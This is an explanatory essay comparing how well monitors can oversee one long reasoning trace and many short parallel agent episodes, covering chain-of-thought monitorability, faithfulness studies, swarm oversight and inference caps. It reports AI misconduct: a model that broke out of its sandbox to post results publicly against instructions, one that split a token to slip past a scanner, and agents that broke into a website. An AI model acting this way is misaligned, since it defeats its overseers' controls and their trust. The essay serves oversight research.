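# Monitoring one long reasoning trace versus many short parallel episodes

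## The same number of tokens as one long trace or many short episodes

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers a question or takes an action. Developers began to release such models in 2024 because the extra writing improves results on hard problems. A person or another program can also read the working for signs that the model is about to do something it should not. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers invest in this monitoring, but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity to do it may be fragile.

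A developer can have one model work on a problem for hours or many copies each work for a few seconds. Both can produce the same amount of such reasoning, but the overseer receives one very long document slowly in the first case and a thousand short ones together in the second. How easy an arrangement is to oversee is a separate question from how capable or dangerous it is. Ease of oversight depends on whether longer reasoning shows more of what a model is up to, how much work it takes to read, and how fast anyone can step in.

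### How a model writes a chain of thought

A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. To produce a token, the model processes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process. The chain of thought is the text the model writes while working, before or between its actions and answers. A reasoning trace is the full record of one run, made up of the chain of thought, tool calls and outputs.

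Token 501 depends on token 500, so a single chain must be generated serially. A second machine cannot write the back half of the chain while the first is still writing the front half. Engineers can shorten each step, for instance by having a small model guess a few tokens ahead for the large one to check, but each token still depends on the ones before it. Generating a chain faster also raises the cost of each token, a trade-off that *Inference economics of language models* (2025) describes.

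A chip can generate more tokens per second by running many streams of text in parallel. For each step, it has to fetch the model's weights (the numbers that training fixed) from memory, and one fetch can serve many streams. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) reports this effect on a small model. A single stream ran at 142 tokens per second, and 96 streams on the same system together reached 962. Total output rose nearly sevenfold, while each stream slowed to about 10 tokens per second.

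An episode is one run of a model from a fresh context (the text available to the model) to its end. Two episodes of the same model share only their weights, unless someone connects them. A swarm is many instances of a model running at the same time, whether or not they are meant to communicate. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reserves "agent swarm" for a system in which one orchestrating model creates subagents as it goes, assigns the work and merges the results. The wider sense is more useful for oversight, since a thousand unconnected copies need watching too.

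### Monitorability and faithfulness

A monitor is a person, model or classifier that inspects another model's activity for signs of a specified problem. Monitorability is how reliably a given monitor can detect a specified property of a model's behaviour from what the monitor can observe. It depends on both the property and the monitor, so one trace may be monitorable for stolen passwords but not for subtle sabotage, or by a strong model but not by a weak one. Faithfulness is how accurately a chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer.

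A chain of thought can be faithful without being monitorable, or the reverse, though people often confuse the two properties. Suppose a coding agent has to make a program pass its tests, and writes that it will delete the third test because it contradicts the specification. The test is actually fine, and the model would have deleted any test it could not pass. The chain is unfaithful because the stated reason played no part in the model's computation. A monitor looking for test tampering still catches the problem, because the model wrote that it would delete the test.

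The opposite failure also occurs, where a monitor has all the material it needs but cannot judge it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked open-weight models to analyse code for security flaws. They altered one direction in the activations of one model, DeepSeek-14B, and found some causal evidence that what the model wrote about the flaws was connected with its verdicts. They then gave a jury of three language models the code, the trace, the model's answer and the reference answer. The jury's labels matched the human ones in 42% of cases, whereas labelling every analysis correct would have matched them in 53%.

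A second study by the same authors found that a monitor could correctly identify the answers changed by a hint from a supposed authority, but seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. The faithfulness of the chains is therefore unverified, though the study did not show that they are unfaithful. The monitor's success is also weak evidence that reading chains of thought helps, because a rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well.

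Faithfulness is harder to measure than monitorability, because nobody can directly observe the model's computation in a form that can be compared with the text. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes an indirect method in which a predictor sees the model's answer and chain of thought on one input, then tries to predict the model's answer on a slightly altered input. A chain that helps the predictor counts as more faithful. Testing monitorability requires only cases with known answers and a count of how many the monitor gets right.

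Monitorability still requires the model to write the relevant reasoning in a readable form. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a primary failure in which a model reasons in an illegible or encoded way, or does not write its reasoning down at all. Unwritten reasoning, carried out in the model's internal activations, is called latent reasoning. The main hope against it is that a model has to write out its reasoning to succeed on hard enough tasks.

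### The million-token example

If each run generates 100 tokens per second, one trace of 1,000,000 tokens takes 10,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 47 minutes. The same number of tokens split into 1,000 episodes of 1,000 tokens each takes 10 seconds if all the episodes run at once.

This example allows two comparisons that are easy to confuse. An equal-total comparison gives the single chain and the swarm the same number of tokens, here a million. An equal-rate comparison matches their tokens per second. Equal totals do not imply equal rates, because the swarm writes 100,000 tokens per second while it runs, and one chain normally cannot use such a rate. A single chain running on the swarm's hardware may grow somewhat faster, but most of the capacity will be idle.

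The swarm can also keep running after the first 10 seconds. If each of the 1,000 slots starts a new episode as soon as the last one ends, each slot completes 360 episodes an hour, for a total of 360,000. In that hour, the single chain writes 360,000 tokens, about as much text as 360 episodes.

| Arrangement | Combined tokens per second | Runs completed | Tokens written | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
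| One long trace | 100 | 1 | 1 million | 2 h 47 min |
| 1,000 short episodes, run once | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1 million | 10 s |
| 1,000 slots kept busy with short episodes | 100,000 | 1 million | 1 billion | 2 h 47 min |
| 1,000 long traces side by side | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1 billion | 2 h 47 min |

The complaint that a swarm produces too much to read may be true or false depending on what the swarm is compared with. At equal token totals, the swarm produces no more text than the single long trace. With all slots busy, it produces a thousand times as much, but the fair comparison is then with a thousand long traces running side by side (the table's last row), which produce just as much as the swarm.

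The example ignores the instructions that each new episode has to read before it starts, and it treats the long trace as one unbroken text, which a trace of this length often is not. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute gave single runs budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens on most tasks and up to 100 million on a simulated cyberattack, counting text read as well as text written. No model they tested in the main experiment could reliably hold that much in context at once. Whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced earlier turns with a summary that the model had written. A million-token trace would be summarized at least seven times at that threshold. A monitor with the complete log can still read passages that are no longer in the model's context.

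The 10-second figure is also idealised. It holds only if the work divides into a thousand independent pieces, or if a thousand separate attempts at the same problem are worth having. Gao and colleagues found that running more subagents at once did not reliably save more time. Of the models they tested as orchestrators, Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running on average, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time while running only a moderate number.

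### Where developers and regulators face the choice

The most ordinary way to choose between one long trace and many short episodes is a menu setting called reasoning effort, which controls how long a model thinks before it answers or acts. Raising it lengthens the trace. A user can instead lower it and ask the same question several times, which produces several short episodes. The two approaches often perform similarly. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared one attempt with reasoning against eight attempts without it on programming problems. On the MBPP+ benchmark, the eight attempts came within 0.2 percentage points of the single attempt's accuracy and took less than half the time and energy. On HumanEval+, the single attempt was 1.3 points more accurate and also faster.

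Studies that match token budgets more closely disagree in the same way. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that a model answered more accurately when it spent 16,000 tokens on parallel attempts than when it spent them on extending one chain. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports the reverse for tasks with many dependent steps, where a majority vote over short samples barely improved on the base model and fell far short of sequential reasoning. McFadyen and colleagues found parallel attempts most useful on self-contained questions and least useful where the model's own actions keep changing its environment. For some work, then, a developer could use either approach, and could choose between them by which is easier to oversee.

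An agent swarm can write more tokens than a single trace could produce in a practical amount of time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 concurrent agents produced a proof about the equations of fluid motion, some 88 hours after the first agents started. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". By OpenAI's count, the agents working on the problem sent one another 2.7 million messages and wrote approximately 130 billion tokens. At 100 tokens per second, a single chain would need about 41 years to write that many tokens. The practical alternatives to this swarm were therefore fewer agents, shorter runs or less communication, rather than one long trace of the same total length.

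Regulation could also influence the choice between one long trace and many short episodes, but at present it does not. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that existing compute thresholds apply to training a model, not to inference, which is running the model after training. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP).

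In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes limiting inference too. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI. The essay's chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes a hard cap on the compute rate of a model's outputs, starting at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, and a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total compute behind any output, including training. Developers would have to report models that run above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which Aguirre equates very roughly with 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips. By that estimate, the rate cap would be equivalent to about 100,000 chips.

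In the million-token example, both the single chain and the swarm would fall well below the reporting line. A common rule of thumb is that each token takes two FLOP per active parameter. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, one chain at 100 tokens per second therefore needs about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, and the swarm of 1,000 needs 2 × 10¹⁶. On paper, 5 million such chains would fit under the cap, but real hardware wastes much of its capacity, so the true number would be several times smaller. A cap at this level would limit how many chains can work together without restricting a chain that runs alone.

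Keep the Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details* defines the inference rate as the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time since the previous one, and includes every computation that could have changed that output. Agents that exchange messages would therefore count together as one system. Episodes with no influence on one another would count separately, provided there was clear reason to believe they were independent. A developer constrained by the cap could run fewer agents for longer or cut the connections between them. The proposal does not choose between these responses, although they would leave overseers with rather different things to monitor.

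### What a monitor may see

Actions (commands, file edits, purchases and answers) are visible in both designs. One long trace shows them in order and from one source. A swarm produces many short sequences, and a monitor has to join the records before it can check whether the sequences together form a larger action.

The chain of thought is also available in both setups, but not everyone can see it in full. Li and colleagues distinguish the raw trace from the processed version that a provider may release instead, and note that a summary can omit the hedging and backtracking a monitor would need. An outside auditor may therefore have much less evidence than the developer, however long the runs are.

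Internal activations are the numbers a network computes to produce each token, and usually only whoever runs the model can record them. Every token has them, so one long trace and many short episodes with the same total number of tokens yield about the same amount of activation data. It is less clear how much activations add to the text itself. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on activations to detect whether particular reasoning steps were present in a trace, and found that classifiers given only the text did about as well.

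The designs differ most in the messages between instances. A single trace has none; the closest equivalent is the summary it passes to its later stretches. A swarm may have a great many, which give a monitor another record to inspect. OpenAI's run produced roughly one message per 48,000 tokens of output. Even without a built-in channel, instances that share files or online services may be able to leave text for one another, so a monitor of supposedly separate episodes also needs records of those files and services.

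Real systems mix the two designs. If about 10,000 agents had shared the mathematics run's 130 billion tokens evenly, each would have written around 13 million, thirteen times as many as the long trace in the example. This estimate is crude because OpenAI moved agents between problems during the run, but it puts the run far closer to a thousand long traces side by side than to a burst of ten-second episodes. Other systems use one long-lived orchestrator that sends out short-lived subagents. The length of each run, the number running at once and the connections between them can all vary separately. A monitor's good record on thousand-token episodes is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on any one of those 10,000 agents.

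## The case that one long reasoner is easier to oversee

The case for one long trace rests on four premises. A model working on a hard task has to write down intermediate results, because it can do only a limited amount of computation before each token, and anyone with the trace can read them. A single trace also keeps each action close to the reasoning that led to it, and an overseer has fewer simultaneous actions to follow when only one process is running.

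### Why hard tasks force a model to write

The first premise is that models cannot do some tasks without writing out their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues, about 40 researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations, argue this in a 2025 position paper. The paper does not compare one long trace with many short ones.

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, networks in which information moves up through a fixed stack of layers. Each trip up the stack, called a forward pass, produces one token. Later passes can look up what earlier passes computed, but a result from the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token, which the next pass reads in. The chain of thought therefore serves as working memory, and any long enough series of dependent steps has to go through it.

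Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made this argument quantitative in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that a model can carry out without passing through something interpretable, such as a written token. Each operation takes at most two numbers, but many pairs can be added at once, so adding *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n* operations in a row. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, they calculated an upper bound on this depth of 11,322 + 20 × log₂ *T*, where *T* is the length of the text in tokens. The bound is about 11,520 at 1,000 tokens and 11,662 at the model's maximum of roughly 131,000 tokens.

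A token late in a long trace thus has only about 1% more hidden serial computation behind it than a token at the end of a short episode. In the million-token example, the long trace runs a million forward passes in sequence and each episode runs only a thousand, but the extra steps all go through text. This limit on latent reasoning does not hold if a model can feed its activations back to itself.

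However, the same bound applies to many swarms. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a refined version of the measure. It gives the same depth for one forward pass at full context length, a whole run, a run that continues from written summaries, and a group of agents that communicate in text. A swarm whose agents communicate in English therefore has to write out its long chains of reasoning, just as a single model does.

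One long trace may still have an indirect advantage. If a developer splits a hard problem into a thousand easy pieces, a model may be able to solve each piece with little or no written reasoning. A model given the whole problem does more of the work in text because the problem is still hard. This advantage depends on how the developer divides the work, and a thousand full attempts at the same hard problem would also have it.

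### Needing to write and tending to write

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a chain of thought may be monitorable. A model may need to reason in text to succeed at the task, or it may tend to reason in text even when it doesn't need to. AI Digest's *What's your AI thinking?* explains that the need arises only when the problem is hard for that particular model. A stronger model may do in its activations the reasoning that a weaker one has to write out.

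A model may write out its reasoning because it tends to or because it needs to, and only the need persists when the model would rather not disclose something. The tendency can disappear if the model learns that someone is reading its reasoning, or if training rewards shorter chains. A model that needs the text can't stop writing it without failing at the task.

Even then, an agent may need to write out its working but not its motive. An agent trying to move stolen money through six accounts without setting off an alarm may have to write down the amounts, dates and balances to keep them consistent. It does not have to write that the money is stolen, so a monitor would have to infer the purpose from the schedule of transfers. Korbak and colleagues also warn that a more advanced model might deliberately obscure the reasoning it has to write.

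Korbak (2025) later gave a second reason in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, which is that models struggle to suppress information in their reasoning even when instructed to. This is a stronger protection than a tendency to reveal information, since it would hold even if a model were reluctant to reveal it. But it lasts only as long as models remain bad at controlling what they write.

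Since both protections can weaken, Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results for each model, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model.

### When the harmful part needs little reasoning

A model may need a long chain of thought for its task without needing any of it for the harmful part. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski et al., 2026) separates these cases into four levels and illustrates them with a model that diagnoses a patient while a monitor tries to tell whether the patient's age influenced the answer.

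| Level | What the model needs written reasoning for | In the diagnosis example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The model can diagnose the patient at once and justify the answer afterwards |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | It has to convert laboratory values in writing, but can take age into account in a single forward pass |
| 2 | Processing the property that the monitor is looking for | Age subtly biases the written working, and cannot affect the answer separately |
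| 3.*m* | Processing that property over at least *m* forward passes in a row | It has to spend *m* consecutive tokens mainly on age |

Bürger and colleagues looked for failures above level 0 using questions that the models had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without a chain of thought. They then compared how often a model gave the right answer with and without a detail about the patient. If it was right 50% of the time with the detail and 30% without it, the detail must have influenced at least (50 − 30) / 50, or 40%, of the correct answers. On a hard medical task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers that needed a chain of thought, yet the chains almost never mentioned that influence.

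Bürger and colleagues expect chains to become monitorable at level 3 once *m* is large enough, provided that the text is legible and training has not pushed the model to hide its reasoning. Even under those conditions, this is a hypothesis, because a model could write about something else during those passes.

The length of a trace is weak evidence of which level applies. An agent may need a million tokens to rebuild a company's billing system because the system is hard to build, but only one forward pass to decide to leave out a security check.

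Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks probably require extended reasoning, especially sabotage or a model copying itself out of its developer's control, because these involve planning and avoiding detection. They leave open whether the most serious harms in general require it. As people give AI systems more authority, causing harm may take less reasoning. For example, an agent with full access to a hospital's records can delete them with one command.

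A developer who wants to rely on reading chains of thought therefore has to show that the model is not dangerous without them. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) requires a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, to show that models cannot cause catastrophes through single forward passes alone. A short episode could issue the same destructive command, so this objection weakens the case for long traces without helping the case for swarms.

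### Finding a readable plan in a million tokens

Korbak and colleagues expect the reasoning that a model has to write out to be readable by default, because models learn from human writing and so tend to use the chain of thought much as people use language. The tokens could still carry meanings that people cannot decode. Some misbehaving models have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning. A monitor may need only one such remark to detect misbehavior, and a longer trace has more places for it to appear. OpenAI reports that monitorability improved with longer chains in its evaluations.

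*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* distinguishes legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) from coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning that matters). Human-like writing helps with legibility but does not guarantee coverage.

A reader can miss even a legible and complete plan in a very long record. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words of English, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words per minute. The model writes that much in under three hours, so in practice another program has to do most of the reading.

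That program may miss a plan whose parts are far apart in the trace. Suppose an agent notes at token 40,000 that an old account has no spending limit, then uses the account at token 700,000. Neither passage looks alarming alone, and a monitor that reads the trace in chunks may flag neither. A monitor benefits from having the whole plan in one document only if it remembers the first fact until it becomes relevant.

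### One record of causes and effects

A single trace makes a suspicious action easier to investigate once a reviewer has found it. She can read backwards from the action to the instructions, tool results and reasoning that came before it. In a swarm, the agent that acted may have received a request from a second agent, which was relying on a third agent's mistake. The reviewer then has to find all three logs and put their events in order.

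The problem is worse when the agents belong to different owners. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects agents to negotiate prices and screen applications in exchanges that people mostly never see. Someone harmed by the result would see only the outcome, and might find nobody with the authority to correct it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) illustrates why a continuous record is useful. OpenAI paused internal access to a model for long-running tasks after the model failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added monitoring of whole trajectories, the sequences of steps in each run. A single long reasoning trace already gives a monitor this kind of sequence.

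But the order of events in a trace does not establish what caused them. A reviewer reading the diagnoses that Bürger and colleagues collected would usually find nothing about the influence of the patient's sex. In a very long run, she might also find a passage that the software had dropped from the model's context before the model acted. To test a suspected cause, someone has to rerun the model without it and compare the results. Reviewers can investigate a swarm in much the same way if it logs the sender, recipient and time of every message, though assembling the record takes more work.

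### Davenport's limit of ten agents

Less also happens at once with a single process. A single agent has no copies to coordinate with, and stopping it prevents it from choosing any further actions. Bariach and Law (2026) argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that interactions among agents can produce behaviour that nobody could predict by aligning each agent separately. Overseeing one agent avoids at least the interactions among copies.

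Tom Davenport, a management scholar who has co-written a book on AI agents, proposes outlawing large swarms of agents. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026), he argues that agents need a human in the loop to behave well, and that this is possible only with a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten". He thinks no person or group of people could keep track of what a larger number were doing. He knows of proposals to have agents monitor one another, but believes that people have to do it.

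Davenport's main examples are OpenAI's mathematics run with about 10,000 agents and the July 2026 incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The agents exchanged messages in both cases, so neither separates the effect of their number from that of their communication. He gives no measurement to support the figure of ten.

The figure is plausible as a limit on one person's attention. Danjou, in *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, describes running a company with five to twenty agents at a time, each returning for a decision within a couple of minutes. He is comfortable with three or four, but past his limit he forgets what an agent was doing and approves emails he has not read properly. He blames the constant switching. Agents that ran for three hours would interrupt him less often, but would also leave three hours of work unreviewed. RedMonk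 (2026), an analyst firm, describes a tool called Gas Town that manages 20 to 30 coding agents, and whose creator discourages people who run fewer than ten from using it. Such a tool helps a person run more agents than Davenport would allow, but does not necessarily help the person follow their work.

Davenport's argument supports running few agents at once, however long their traces are. Nine agents writing million-token traces would satisfy his limit while producing about 40,000 words per minute, far more than anyone could read. A developer could also comply by running the thousand short episodes nine at a time, which would take about 19 minutes and involve no long trace. The limit is based on human attention, so it matters much less if automated monitors turn out to work.

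A single agent can also take more actions than a person can review. If it uses a tool once every 500 tokens, a million-token trace contains 2,000 actions, one every five seconds. OpenAI notes that the persistence of long-running models gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. One of those actions might start a script that sends thousands of requests while the model goes on to something else.

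A single agent may start others. Newport (2026) explains in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* that popular coding agents commonly create their own swarms from a single prompt loop, a program that calls a model repeatedly. An overseer who wants only one stream of actions has to restrict both how many agents the user starts and what the agent can start.

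## The case that many short episodes are easier to oversee

In the million-token example, a person can read one of the thousand 1,000-token episodes in about three minutes and reach a verdict on it without remembering anything from the others. Reading all of them would still take as long as reading the single long trace. Starting each episode with a fresh context also stops plans and errors from building up, and overseers can compare similar episodes and discard a suspicious one without losing much work.

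These advantages rest mainly on one assumption, which is that no memory or message passes between episodes.

### What separate episodes make easier

A monitor can hold a complete short episode in its context, so it doesn't have to work from summaries or chunks. This helps only if the harm is visible within a single episode. Suppose the agent in one episode copies a customer list into a folder for debugging, and the agent in another publishes that folder because it was told to publish everything there. Each record looks acceptable alone, so a monitor would find the leak only by connecting the two.

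The fresh context matters most for long-running mistakes and plans. An agent that misreads a specification at the start of a long run may build on the mistake for hours, whereas a new episode starts from the specification again. A harmful plan that takes 40 steps has to fit into one episode or start over in the next. This protection disappears if an agent can leave notes for a later one in a file, a database or a report to an orchestrator, because the episodes then work much like one long run.

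Even complete isolation does not remove a tendency that training put into the weights. If a model tends to skip a slow security check, every copy may skip it without coordinating.

When many episodes do the same kind of work, an overseer can compare them to find unusual ones. If a thousand episodes each process one invoice, and 990 make two tool calls while ten make thirty, she can start with those ten. She can also read a random sample to estimate how common a problem is. A single agent processing the same invoices also produces similar stretches of text to compare, but how it handles one invoice may affect how it handles the next.

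Comparing episodes reveals little if they all go wrong in the same way. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a method for using a small pilot to estimate how many of a team's agents contribute independent evidence. The method takes into account how much the agents' answers differ and how strongly their errors are correlated. For some teams, this number may have a hard ceiling, after which adding agents provides no more independent evidence. A thousand matching answers from copies of one model may therefore provide much less evidence than a thousand independent checks.

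Giving reviewers different information can reduce this problem. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes how Cursor, a maker of coding tools, gave one reviewer an agent's full transcript, another only its output and a third only the codebase. None of them caught everything, but their combined judgement was more reliable.

Discarding a short episode wastes little computation. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of the thousand episodes, rerunning those ten takes 10,000 tokens, or 1% of the total. A false alarm near the end of the long trace could waste almost a million tokens, unless the developer has saved a checkpoint to restart from. Overseers of short episodes can therefore use a more sensitive monitor. But discarding an episode does not undo a payment it has already made, so this advantage assumes that the episode's actions are reversible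 or wait for approval.

### Factored cognition and process supervision

The idea of overseeing AI through small pieces of work is older than reasoning models. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train models on problems too complex for a person to judge directly. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, has copies of a model answer them, and combines the results. The model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, and the person repeats the process with the improved model.

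"Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts" tested iterated amplification on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a graph. The models learned the tasks without being given correct answers to the hard questions. However, a program rather than a person broke the questions down, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people can divide up less orderly problems.

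Ought, a non-profit research lab, studied that question with human participants. It used the term factored cognition for solving a problem in small steps, each done by someone who sees only a little of the context. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes an experiment with short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant judged one step of an argument without seeing the review or the other steps. Participants exposed some false claims by finding an implausible step, but they often disagreed about whether a step was valid. Ought concluded that the method was brittle even for arguments with only a few steps.

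Ought later applied the idea to language models. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) inspected the records of programs that made many small calls to a model. When a step failed, they divided it further or gave it more context. Accuracy at describing the placebo in a clinical trial rose from 25% to 65%, and accuracy at answering questions about research papers rose from 38% to 69%. These results support the claim that small steps make errors easier to locate and fix. They do not show that a model could divide an unfamiliar problem equally well, because people refined each program by hand.

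Stuhlmüller and his Ought colleague Jungwon Byun made the broader argument in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). A process-based system follows steps that people can understand and supervisors judge directly, whereas developers train an outcome-based system on its final results. Stuhlmüller and Byun argued that process-based systems would be more useful where results take years to arrive, as in long-range forecasting, and safer because they would have less incentive to game a measure of success. They also warned that outcome-based systems would be hard to abandon once established.

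A supervisor who scores each step on its merits gives a model no reward for a trick whose benefit comes 500 steps later. She can score the steps of a single long trace the same way, so this is a stronger argument for small, checked steps than for separate episodes.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes something closer to the swarm. Drexler argued that developers could build highly capable AI as a collection of services, each doing a bounded task with bounded time and resources, rather than as one agent with long-term goals. He thought such services could even automate AI research. They would also differ in design and knowledge. Drexler thought these differences could make collusion between systems harder, but a thousand copies of one model do not have this protection.

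### OpenAI's long-running model

The model that OpenAI took out of internal use in 2026 provides some evidence from practice. In one test, it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox, a restricted environment for running code, was supposed to block outside access. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked, but this one spent an hour finding a vulnerability and then posted its result publicly.

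In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been asked to solve. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while its program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole string. It wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

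OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. It trained the model to remember them better, and reports that the model then stayed aligned through longer runs. Many existing controls judge one action at a time, but OpenAI also added a trajectory monitor that considers the run as a whole. If the run shows signs that the model is bypassing a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue.

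OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI considered all the misses low in severity. In one miss, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out before it ran. The replays could not reproduce the original runs exactly, so they are only a rough test of the monitor.

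The finding about memory supports using short episodes, since the instructions are never far back in a short context. But OpenAI gave no figures for how quickly memory declined with length. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, doubts that forgetting was the problem and thinks the model was putting its goals ahead of its instructions. The token case fits his explanation better, because the model described the restriction while it was evading it.

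The long run gave the model time to find the hole in its sandbox. A ten-second episode would have ended long before the hour was up. However, OpenAI compared the model with less persistent predecessors and did not report running the same model under a shorter limit, so its account cannot separate the effects of a long run from those of training a model to keep trying.

Short episodes could also have made the token case harder to catch. If two episodes had each written one fragment and a third had joined them, a monitor reading each episode separately would have had less evidence than one that could follow the whole sequence. OpenAI's experience is therefore a reason both to keep a model's instructions fresh and to review related actions together.

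### A task that splits and a task that does not

Some work cannot be divided into short, separate pieces. Lecture slides from UT Austin contrast two coding tasks. In the first, several agents correct different documentation files, each with its own input, output and test of success.

Isolated episodes suit tasks that divide into independent parts. Suppose a company has 1,000 short pages of documentation for a finished piece of software. Each episode receives one page, runs the examples on it and corrects any that fail. No page depends on how another is corrected, so a reviewer can reject the changes to page 12 and rerun that episode without affecting the other pages.

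In the second task, agents repair a new compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, until an operating system's kernel boots. The kernel stops at the first failure, so every agent sees the same bug, edits the same code and undoes the others' work. No agent can see the second failure until one has fixed the first, and the right repair may depend on why an earlier agent changed the code. Dividing the job into fresh episodes would not remove this dependence, because each new agent would need a record of the earlier repairs, which would carry information between episodes.

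A better test can sometimes make such work easier to divide. The developer could build most of the kernel with a compiler known to work and use the new one for only a few files. Each agent could then get different files and look for a different bug. The agents would still be editing the same compiler, though, so someone would have to check that their fixes worked together.

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project in which sixteen agents worked through nearly 2,000 sessions and produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel. The agents shared a codebase, so each session could affect later ones, and an overseer could not have treated the sessions as independent episodes.

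Agents may share information even when their work is easy to divide. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, report that 1,000 agents reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem using a shared database. A formal proof is easy to divide because software can check each intermediate result, whoever wrote it.

Developers have practical reasons to connect their agents. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, explains that parallel coding agents make unstated choices about style and unusual cases, and that these choices used to conflict. The arrangements that worked for his company, Cognition, let several agents contribute ideas but keep the writing in a single thread. At Cursor, two planning agents unknowingly built the same idea in different places, so the company had its agents record decisions in shared design documents. Epoch AI notes in *Why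 future AI agents will be trained to work together* that parallel instances perform better when they share important context and lessons. A developer may thus have to choose between better results and the isolation that makes episodes easier to oversee.

### What more agents add

Adding more agents may not help much with hard problems, even when the agents can share what they know. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that extra agents mainly provide speed, and that the benefit of adding them for harder problems shrinks quickly and may stop altogether. In his example, output grows as the number of agents raised to some power. Doubling the output takes four times as many agents if the exponent is 0.5, and 32 times as many if it is 0.2. Naam acknowledges that the experimental evidence is thinner than he would like.

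Some results support him. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that when identical agents voted on an answer, the benefit of each additional agent soon fell towards zero. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), going from one agent to eight reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, on logical reasoning by about 27%. Newer models may work better in teams. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* summarises tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in which going from one agent to ten produced the largest improvement. After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of teams of 10 and 30, but the smaller teams caught up given more time.

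Other results are less favourable to Naam's argument. Understanding AI also describes a study from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley in which teams beat single agents on some benchmarks even when the single agents had ample time. On one task, only the team finished. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared teams with single agents on a coding benchmark, using two models at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four settings.

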